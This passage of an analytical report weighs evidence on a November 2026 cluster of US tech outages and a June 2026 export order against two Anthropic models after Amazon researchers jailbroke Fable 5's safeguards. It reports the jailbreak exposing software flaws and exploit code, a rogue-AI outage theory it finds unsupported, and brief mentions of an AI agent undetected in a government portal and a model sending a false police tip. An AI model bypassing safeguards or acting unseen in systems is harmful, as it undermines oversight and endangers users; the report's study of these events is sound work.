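| FAA, 13 November | A badly installed, wrongly configured device that set off a flood of data | The FAA | Preliminary analysis; the companies involved dispute the blame |
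| Workday, 13 November | Systems at a backup site wrote to live databases | Workday, through its customers | No public report from the company |
| United Airlines, 16 November | None | – | Short statements only |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | JPMorgan Chase | Short statements only |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | A software patch | Director of National Intelligence | No technical report |

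Microsoft gave the fullest account of its own failure. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), the company had introduced a defect into its gateway servers in July, which went unnoticed until a routine switch of Teams traffic put extra load on the gateway. About 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers froze, the network sent their traffic to the others, until more than 80 per cent had stopped responding. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was one of the services that went down. Microsoft said that neither cyber activity nor AI agents had played a part.

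The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country at 3.54 p.m. on Friday 13 November and allowed them again at 8.15 p.m. AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised the FAA's network. Radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports.

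On 1 December the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described the findings of a preliminary analysis to a House subcommittee. According to his account, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and eventually forced the installation through. This flooded a backup copper line with signals, which then spread across the network.

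The companies give different accounts. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, said the device had worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (Burke, 2026, *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown*). HPE's chief executive added that the device wasn't a router, and that L3Harris didn't need a broadcasting feature that was switched on (AVweb, *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*).

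This quarrel strengthens the case against an attack. The two companies are arguing over whose equipment or settings were at fault, and neither has suggested that a hacker was involved, though that would have been a convenient excuse for both.

Evidence on the other four is weaker. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, collected the public information in *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026). He found no public report from Workday, only accounts from customers and others of what the company had told them. He found nothing on what kind of failure United had. Pilots had reported trouble with a system that calculates an aircraft's final weight before take-off, and departures stopped for about an hour and 40 minutes. JPMorgan gave only a brief explanation, "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", and said that nothing indicated a cyber cause.

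Even brief details can change when news outlets repeat them. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) misreported JPMorgan's software bug as a "hardware bug". bdnews24's *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), summarising an article in The Guardian, misdated the Arkansas failure to 12 November, the day Microsoft's outage began.

The NSA said that its network had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", according to Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026). The same day, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the trouble to patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing reports by Nextgov and The Record, says that both outlets' unnamed sources supported his account. But The Record could not establish whether an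 AI or a person had found the PHP flaw.

### Findings, expectations and a relayed theory

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, spoke first and most often. On the evening of the ground stop, a reporter asked whether he could rule out a cyberattack or rogue AI with complete certainty. "There's nothing completely certain right now," he replied, according to The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage*. The failure looked mechanical to him, but he wouldn't rule anything out. He said that nobody had claimed responsibility and that officials had picked up no chatter and seen no "footprints" of an intruder.

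Three days later, on Fox News, he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports much the same reasons as before. Nobody had claimed an attack, and officials saw no suspicious traffic and no trace of anyone going in or out. By then the FAA had identified two suspect sites and Microsoft had published its report, which would justify more certainty about the FAA and Microsoft outages. But the failures at United and JPMorgan were only hours old. ICD 203 would have required an intelligence analyst to explain what had changed.

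In the same interview, Mullin passed on a theory from a technology expert he didn't name. The expert suggested that AI programs able to write and repair their own code were making changes that spread through older systems and eventually overran them. Mullin said the idea "kind of makes sense". Outlook India points out that he identified no such program and offered no technical evidence.

Headlines then stated the theory more strongly. Hindustan Times reported in its headline that Mullin said AI "likely caused" the outages. The next day, a Fortune headline said the White House was "starting to admit" that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", although Mullin had just said he was nearly sure there was no attack. On the Army's scale, the theory's source would rate F, because the public can't judge an unnamed expert. The information would rate 5, improbable, at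 least as it applies to the FAA and Microsoft, whose findings contradict it.

Bedford was in a better position to know, although on 14 November he knew less than his words suggested. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". His staff hadn't found the root cause by then, so this could have been true simply because they had barely begun to look. His December testimony carries more weight because it describes, step by step, how the failure happened. Officials and the developer of SMART, an AI-supported tool for planning air traffic, said the tool wasn't involved, and Bedford's account explains the failure without it. An AI explanation was tempting because the FAA had announced on 10 November that it would expand SMART to all 22 centres.

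On 17 November Clayton said there were no signs of a cyberattack, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). The next day he told the House Homeland Security Committee that, "based on what we know today", these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". That qualifier was good practice, but he dropped it in his next sentence, when he said the outages were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". Read literally, that statement does not rule out an attack by a lone criminal.

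Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had worked at the NSA for more than a decade, gave a more careful version of the AI explanation. She said on Fox Business that large organisations were using AI to find flaws in their own code, and that the patches were sometimes breaking things. Townhall (2026) quotes her as calling this "my expectation". She was drawing on experience and didn't claim to have seen the logs.

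The Washington Sun then reported that bank executives and NSA officials had told Congress much the same. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this as a confession, while *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) qualified it with "reportedly". Both articles relayed the same Washington Sun report, so they are not two separate confirmations. Nextgov's two unnamed sources, who thought that most of the outages were linked to rapid patching, may be a separate confirmation, or they may have heard the same briefing.

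Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, publicly backed the claim on 24 November, when he blamed recent banking glitches on real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). He should know how fast his own bank is patching. But Bank of America had said on 16 November that its services had no outage, so he was not an authority on JPMorgan's outage. The explanation also suits banks, because breaking something while protecting customers looks better than simply making a mistake.

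### Four explanations against the evidence

The table below is one way to arrange these statements and findings as Heuer recommended. Each cell shows how well a piece of evidence fits an explanation.

| Evidence | Hostile attack | AI acting on its own | Unrelated faults | Hurried patching of AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody claimed responsibility | Slightly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
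| No traces of an intruder | Against | Slightly against | Fits | Fits |
| Causes found at Microsoft, the FAA and Workday | Strongly against | Strongly against | Fits | Against |
| A PHP patch at the NSA | Against | Against | Fits | Fits best |
| Six disruptions in six days | Fits | Fits | Slightly against | Fits |

Most public discussion that week focused on the last row, which fits three of the four explanations and so barely helps to choose between them. The third row is far more useful, because it fits an attack only if the attacker arranged a fault in a fibre-optic line in Arkansas and then waited for a technician to force an installation through.

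An AI acting on its own would also have left evidence. An agent with permission to change a system doesn't need to break in, so a lack of break-in signs is only weak evidence against this explanation. But the agent's changes should appear in the records engineers keep of every change. Microsoft investigated this possibility and ruled it out. At the FAA, a human technician made the change. Nobody has published such records for United or JPMorgan, so the theory is unsupported and untested in those two cases.

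The patching explanation needs more care, because people used "AI caused it" to make at least three different claims: that an AI agent changed a live system, that an AI wrote a faulty patch, or that an AI found a flaw and people rushed out a patch that broke something. Neuberger and the congressional official quoted by the Washington Sun meant the third. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also described technical teams rushing to fix flaws that AI had found, and some of their patches causing failures. Each claim calls for a different remedy, and the third mostly calls for better testing of patches.

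Even that modest version of the patching explanation doesn't account for most of the six outages. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with fibre under a long-planned upgrade, and had first tried to install the device three weeks earlier. Microsoft's defect dated from July. Workday's trouble began at its backup site, apparently during a test. Reporting explicitly ties only the NSA's outage to a security patch, as Hochstein noted at the time. JPMorgan's bug and United's failure could also have come from patches, but neither company has said so.

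The best explanation for the six outages is a mixture of ordinary faults at Microsoft, the FAA and Workday, a security patch at the NSA, and unknown causes in the other two cases. The NSA explanation is the least certain because it relies on Clayton and a few unnamed people. If the PHP story turned out to be wrong, none of the six outages would be a confirmed case of patching.

### What silence is worth

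Mullin based his 98 per cent mainly on things that investigators had not seen. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how far such an absence should move a judgement. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A chance of 20 per cent, for example, means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of this evidence if there was an attack ÷ chance of this evidence if there was a fault)

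The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Suppose that 60 per cent of attacks bring no claim of responsibility, 20 per cent leave no traces, and faults never produce a claim or traces of an attack. If the two clues are independent, both a claim and traces would be missing in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of attacks. They are always missing after a fault, so finding neither multiplies the odds of an attack rather than a fault by 0.12.

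An analyst who initially gave an attack a 2 per cent chance has starting odds of 0.0204. Multiplying by 0.12 gives odds of 0.00245, or a chance of 0.24 per cent. One who began at 20 per cent goes from odds of 0.25 to 0.03, or a chance of 2.9 per cent. The second analyst's final estimate is about twelve times the first's, even though they agree about the evidence.

The starting figure therefore matters a great deal, and events in November 2026 were reasons not to set it too low. That same week, hackers planted malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations through a supplier called Optimizely. According to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, the CIA, the FBI and the Treasury's financial crimes unit had also been breached recently. But big outages usually have ordinary causes. The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic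 control communications outage* (2026) notes only one other nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. The FAA traced that one, in January 2023, to contractors who had deleted files by mistake.

With the invented probabilities above, Mullin would have had to start at about a 14.5 per cent chance of an attack to end at 2 per cent. That is a reasonable starting point, so his number isn't absurd. But he didn't give a starting point, and he may have meant only that he was very sure.

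It is also unclear whether the 98 per cent applied to each outage or to all five that had happened by the time he spoke. If each had a 2 per cent chance of being an attack, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one was an attack would be 9.6 per cent. To be 98 per cent sure that none was an attack, he would have needed to put the chance for each at about 0.4 per cent.

Two of the calculation's assumptions bias the result towards reassurance. One is that the clues are independent, but a spy skilled enough to leave no traces is also unlikely to claim responsibility. If 95 per cent of traceless attacks bring no claim, the evidence multiplies the odds by 0.19, and the analyst who began at 20 per cent ends at 4.5 per cent instead of 2.9.

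The other assumption is that someone has searched properly. Services Australia missed OpenAI's agent in its Medicare portal for 84 days. Within hours of an outage, investigators might find no traces of a real attack 80 per cent of the time because they haven't had time to look. In that case, the analyst who started at 20 per cent should lower the estimate only to 10.7 per cent. Mullin's three reasons were weak on the evening of 13 November and grew stronger as the searches went on, although he described them in almost the same words throughout.

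An identified cause is stronger evidence against an attack than silence is. Suppose investigators identify a specific, convincing fault in 70 per cent of outages caused by faults, but in only 5 per cent of those caused by attacks, where it would be a false lead or a disguise. Such a finding multiplies the odds of an attack by a further 0.07, which takes the analyst who had reached 2.9 per cent down to about 0.2 per cent. The FAA has produced such a finding and United hasn't, but Mullin gave a single figure for both outages.

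### "Too coincidental"

Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer drew the opposite conclusion from the timing, saying on 18 November that so many outages within a few days were "too coincidental" to be business as usual.

Coincidences of this sort are easy to calculate if outages strike independently at a steady average rate. The chance of exactly *k* outages in a period is then

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

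where λ is the average number for a period of that length and e is about 2.718. Assume one major outage a week, which is a guess. The average for five days is then 5/7, or 0.71. The chance of four or more in a given five-day window comes out at about 0.6 per cent, or one in 160. On that figure, Schumer seems to have a strong case.

But he picked those five days after seeing that they were bad. A year contains 73 separate five-day windows, and at an average of one outage a week, the chance that at least one of them has four or more outages is about 36 per cent. If the five days may start on any date, the chance rises to roughly two in three, so most years would include a stretch like that.

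There were five outages from 12 to 16 November. The chance of at least one of the year's 73 five-day windows containing five or more outages is about 6 per cent, rising to roughly one in six if the five days can start on any date. A year with such a cluster would be unusual, but that hardly proves anything.

The result also depends on what counts as a major outage. Hochstein's list for 12 to 17 November has nine entries, including sign-in problems at the Marriott hotel chain and errors at Anthropic. If outages average one a week, the chance of nine or more in six given days is about three in ten million. But a count that includes sign-in problems needs a higher rate, because failures that small are more common. At five a week, the chance is about 3 per cent. Reporters were also looking for more failures after the airports closed, and problems with a hotel's website might not have made national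 news in a quieter week.

A common cause, such as a wave of patching, raises the outage rate for everyone at once. If it doubled or tripled the number of outages, clusters would be much less surprising.

| Average rate | Four or more in a given five days | Five or more in a given five days |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Two a week | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Three a week | 17% | 6.7% |

Four or more outages within five days are about 27 times as likely if outages average three a week as if they average one. An analyst who began with a 10 per cent suspicion that something had tripled the rate would raise it to 75 per cent on that evidence, provided the analyst had chosen the five days beforehand. If the evidence is only that such a cluster occurred at some point in a year, the same analyst should reach about 23 per cent. Schumer was right that the timing is evidence, but its weight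 depends heavily on how he came to look at that week.

The timing also can't show what any common cause was. A hostile campaign that tripled the rate of outages would produce the same table as a wave of patching. Analysts have to examine the individual causes to distinguish the two, and most of the known ones don't involve a common cause. A fairer test of the patching theory would cover a longer period. If hurried patches had been breaking systems all autumn, outages should also have risen in September and October, and more of them should have followed the release of urgent fixes. CityNews lists a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October, but it began with a power problem.

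### Schumer's red team, and a judgement

Schumer wanted Trump and Clayton to appoint a "red team" of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. He repeated the demand in a Senate speech, reproduced in KVML's *Schumer: Nationwide Tech Outages*, and treated Trump's dismissal of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as a sign that the outages weren't routine. But a president might dismiss a cyber official after an attack, after a run of embarrassing accidents or for unrelated reasons, so the dismissal doesn't help decide between explanations.

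There is no public sign that Trump or Clayton appointed the team, or that Congress received a report by the deadline. Congress did hear testimony from Bedford on 1 December, but it covered only one of the six outages. That left much of the investigating to the organisations that had failed. Erin Applebaum, a lawyer who represents passengers, called this "a recipe for shortcuts" in *Analysts Call For Investigation, Audit On US Nationwide Outages* (Rice), and wanted a congressional committee or an outside expert to oversee the work. A red team would have met that objection with few resources. ICD 203 already obliges Clayton's analysts to consider alternatives, so he could have assigned the job without a new law.

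On the public evidence, an attack almost certainly did not cause the ground stop. Confidence in this judgement is high because the FAA has a detailed account and two companies with opposed interests both blame equipment or its settings. An attack almost certainly did not cause Microsoft's outage either, but confidence is moderate because the account comes from the company alone. A patch very likely caused the NSA's trouble, though confidence is moderate at best without a technical report. An attack on United or JPMorgan is very unlikely, but confidence is low because neither has published more than a few sentences. An AI acting on its own almost certainly did not cause the ground stop, and there is no good evidence that one caused any of the other incidents.

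Heuer's last step was to name the events that would change the answer. On 22 November, Clayton made a forecast: "We are going to have glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" (Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*). He attributed this to updates of AI models and computing (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*). At one major outage a week, the chance of at least one more within four weeks is 98 per cent even if every fault is unrelated, so his forecast was very likely to come true whether or not he was right about the cause. The records of what changed on United's and JPMorgan's systems before 16 November would be a much better test of his explanation, but by early December neither company had published them.

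## Acting before the evidence is in: the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Officials could wait for evidence during the November outages because engineers were already repairing the systems, whatever the cause. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department decided not to wait. About a day after Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, the department issued an order that cut off customers worldwide from two Anthropic models.

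### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

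Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the NSA replied that users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

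The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't describe the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

| Date (2026) | Event |
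|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

### The letter and the law

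Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to restrict the models. He sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence until further notice to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

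Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night when he realised the order would have this effect, and that Lutnick said this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

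Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order's legal basis was shaky in two places. Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which covers exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. But his order covered foreigners from every country, and he didn't say how a spy would use Fable. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

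It was also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only answers and never sees the model's weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could argue that a foreign company may train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. But the regulations already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it with enough effort.

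The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was a little less critical of the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he found the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

This kind of letter can be sent quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter, unlike a licence application, doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global (2026)). That helps in an emergency, but it also leaves out three departments that might have asked to see the evidence.

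### What each side said

The government's case comes from Kessler, unnamed officials and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also reports officials' view of how Anthropic behaved. Anthropic gave its side in two posts. It published the first, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the night of the order, and the second on the day Commerce lifted it.

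| Question | Government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak open up? | The full cyber abilities of the stronger model | A few known, minor software flaws, and a demonstration of how to exploit one |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix it? | Yes, according to Sacks | No, and officials gave no details |
| Did the government test the model itself? | Yes, according to Kessler and an unnamed official | By 12 June it had offered only "verbal evidence" |
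| Were the safeguards good enough? | CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes, according to an unnamed official | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" |

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, is the best outside witness on the first question because she read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic gave her the report, but she could judge its contents for herself. Her account contradicts the claim that the jailbreak opened everything, at least judging by what Amazon had demonstrated.

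Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete. On 12 June it said the technique had identified a few minor flaws. It did not add until 30 June that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's later tests suggest that this code was unremarkable, but a reader of the first statement would have thought the model had only found flaws.

The two accounts of CAISI's opinion can both be true, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still have a flaw that officials want fixed. But the favourable account comes from a company that badly needed it, and the unfavourable one comes from an official defending the order.

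Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The letter came about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, which is long enough to confirm that a jailbreak works but probably not to learn how far it reaches. Officials felt they had "proof", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, but proof that the bypass existed didn't settle Amodei's argument on the calls that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a general one.

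On 18 June, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing facts. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve questions, including who had tested the model, whether they had held other models to the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

### Other possible motives

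Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He relied on one unnamed source and couldn't establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter. A day later Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, summarised the same report but wrote that the White House suspected the group of using Amazon's jailbreak, which is a different claim. Semafor had updated Albergotti's article in the meantime, so Nolan may have been summarising an earlier version.

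Lutnick had chosen export law, so he would have had to direct the order against foreigners whatever his reason. That focus seems to fit a worry about China better than a worry about a jailbreak, which would be just as useful to a criminal in the United States, but it doesn't show which worry he had. The way the restrictions ended doesn't suggest that nationality was the main concern either. Fable 5 went back to users worldwide, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* could not establish what Anthropic had changed to keep foreigners out.

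Anthropic was also in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for "all lawful purposes". Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, who had described the NSA's Mythos test the day before the order, asked whether the administration was acting on objective security concerns "or something else". The administration's hostility to Anthropic doesn't show that the alarm was insincere, since officials who already distrusted the company would also have been quicker to believe Amazon.

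Irritation is the best documented of these motives because officials admitted to it. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously. Another, quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), thought the solution might be an "attitude fix".

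A company's attitude affects the risk if it determines how long a vulnerability goes unfixed. But according to this account, the same jailbreak in a more polite company's model would not have led to an order.

### Comparing Fable 5 with other models

The best technical evidence against the order is a baseline comparison, a check on whether older models, ordinary tools or people could have done the same thing. Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

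If those results are right, an attacker who used the jailbreak for these tasks gained nothing. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and in its post it didn't report success rates or how much help the prompts contained. A model that finds a flaw in nine attempts out of ten is much more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty, though both "could" find it. The flaws were also already known, so some of the models may have been trained on descriptions of them. CAISI could have repeated the tests in a few days.

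A bigger limitation is that a task every model can do doesn't distinguish a weak model from a strong one. Officials weren't worried about Haiku, and one told Axios that other models were no threat to national security because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. To address the officials' concern about Mythos, testers would have to try the jailbreak on a much harder test, such as UK AISI's simulated company network.

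| Model | Task that any recent model can do | Task that only Mythos 5 can do |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Succeeds | Fails |
| Fable 5, safeguards working | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fable 5, jailbroken | Succeeds, as Amazon found | Unknown to the public |
| Mythos 5 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Anthropic was right to call the problem minor if a jailbroken Fable 5 fails in the right-hand column, but if it succeeds, the officials were right to be alarmed, however dull Amazon's examples were. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the model-by-model results it published belong to the left-hand column.

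Baseline comparisons can also make regulators too lenient. If every developer may defend its model by comparing it with competitors' models, no single model is ever to blame, even when all of them together have made attacks easier. That is a fair argument for a rule that applies to every developer, but it doesn't support an order against only one, because attackers can use another model.

### Scoring a jailbreak

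Anthropic thinks part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. It sets the classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5 to block many that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer requests in this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's discovery as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

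It has started drafting a four-criterion severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The right-hand column below applies the 30 June draft to the reported jailbreak.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts, well beyond what existing tools offer | Low, if Anthropic's comparison holds |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low according to Anthropic, high according to officials |
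| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and takes little skill to turn into an attack | Unclear: the technique was fairly simple, but the flaws were minor |
| Discoverability | People can easily find or look up the technique | Probably high: Amazon found it within two days of the release |

Anthropic didn't say in that version how to combine the four scores, though the method can change which technique ranks as more dangerous. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 4. A famous trick that works first time on every task, but only produces help any free chatbot would give, scores 0, 4, 4 and 4. A secret and difficult technique that unlocks everything Mythos 5 can do scores 4, 4, 1 and 1. Adding the scores gives 12 for the useless trick and 10 for the dangerous technique. Multiplying them gives 0 and 16, which puts them in the right order.

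Multiplying also makes sense because the first two criteria describe how much an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon somebody is likely to use the jailbreak. Amazon's jailbreak would then score low even if it was easy to find, provided Anthropic is right about the first criterion. Its score on that criterion would also fall as competing models improved. The companies drafting the scale will have an interest in the scores, so a government that wants to act on them would have to do its own scoring.

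### When to act on weak evidence

Officials who wait for proof are taking a risk too. A simple rule for comparing the two risks is to act when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is the amount of harm that acting would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting. It's easy to go wrong by putting all the possible harm into *H*, instead of only the part that the action would prevent.

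All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that, over 18 days, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will use a jailbroken Fable 5 in an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is 0.05 × $10 billion, or $500 million. If withdrawing the model costs $200 million, the order seems well worth the cost.

But suppose that nine out of ten such attackers would have used another model and done just as much damage. Removing Fable 5 then lowers the chance of the attack only from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The order prevents 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, in expected harm and costs four times that. The other $450 million in expected harm remains with or without the order.

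On 12 June officials didn't know whether attackers had an equally good alternative. Call *q* the probability that the jailbreak opened up abilities that no other model offered, in which case the order would prevent the whole $500 million. The order is worth its cost if

*q* × 500 + (1 − *q*) × 50 > 200,

which is true when *q* is more than one-third. With these numbers, an official could reasonably issue the order while believing that Anthropic was probably right.

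The same official should have wanted a quick test. Suppose *q* is 40 per cent. An order that lasts 18 days whatever happens has an expected net benefit of $30 million. Now suppose a three-day test could settle the question, and the official would lift the order at once if it showed Anthropic was right. If harm and cost both build up evenly over time, the expected net benefit rises to $105 million. That is $5 million from the first three days, plus a 40 per cent chance of $250 million from the other fifteen.

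*C* must also include any harm the order causes. Security staff use these models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If taking the models away raised the chance of a $10 billion attack by half a percentage point, the added expected loss would cancel out the $50 million.

### Was the order justified?

The case for the order is that wrongly restricting a model is much easier to undo than wrongly leaving it available. Commerce could restore access, as it did, but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. Anthropic had described the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards as exceptional and said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The NSA thought users could remove those safeguards, and each day of delay gave others time to find the technique for doing so. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for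 hours", according to IAPP.

Those are good reasons for a short pause, but they don't justify an order "until further notice" with no stated test for lifting it. The company could get its model back, but customers couldn't recover the working days they lost, and a British MP, Al Carns, said that hospitals had been using Fable 5. Commerce could instead have taken the narrower step of asking Anthropic to pass every security request to the older Opus 4.8 while CAISI ran its tests. Anthropic now does this with the requests that Fable 5 blocks.

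The urgency argument is weakest for Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given selected partners a model with fewer safeguards, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no new reason to end their access to Mythos 5.

Critics also objected that there was no standard. Anthropic said that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. The official's remark about the bar that Mythos had set partly answers this objection, since that bar would spare weaker models. But developers can't test their models against a remark to a reporter, and the agencies had until August to finish the benchmark that the June executive order called for. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the episode a lesson in "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos,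 Fable*).

The third objection came from defenders. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter urging the administration to "Free Fable". Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that they would stake their reputations on their view "whatever the paper says". The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what Amazon had found.

This objection conflicts somewhat with the baseline comparison. If Opus 4.8 can do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, defenders could use Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Ordinary Fable 5 users were already complaining that its safeguards blocked routine security work, so they probably lost little in that field. The Glasswing partners lost much more, because nothing else matched Mythos 5.

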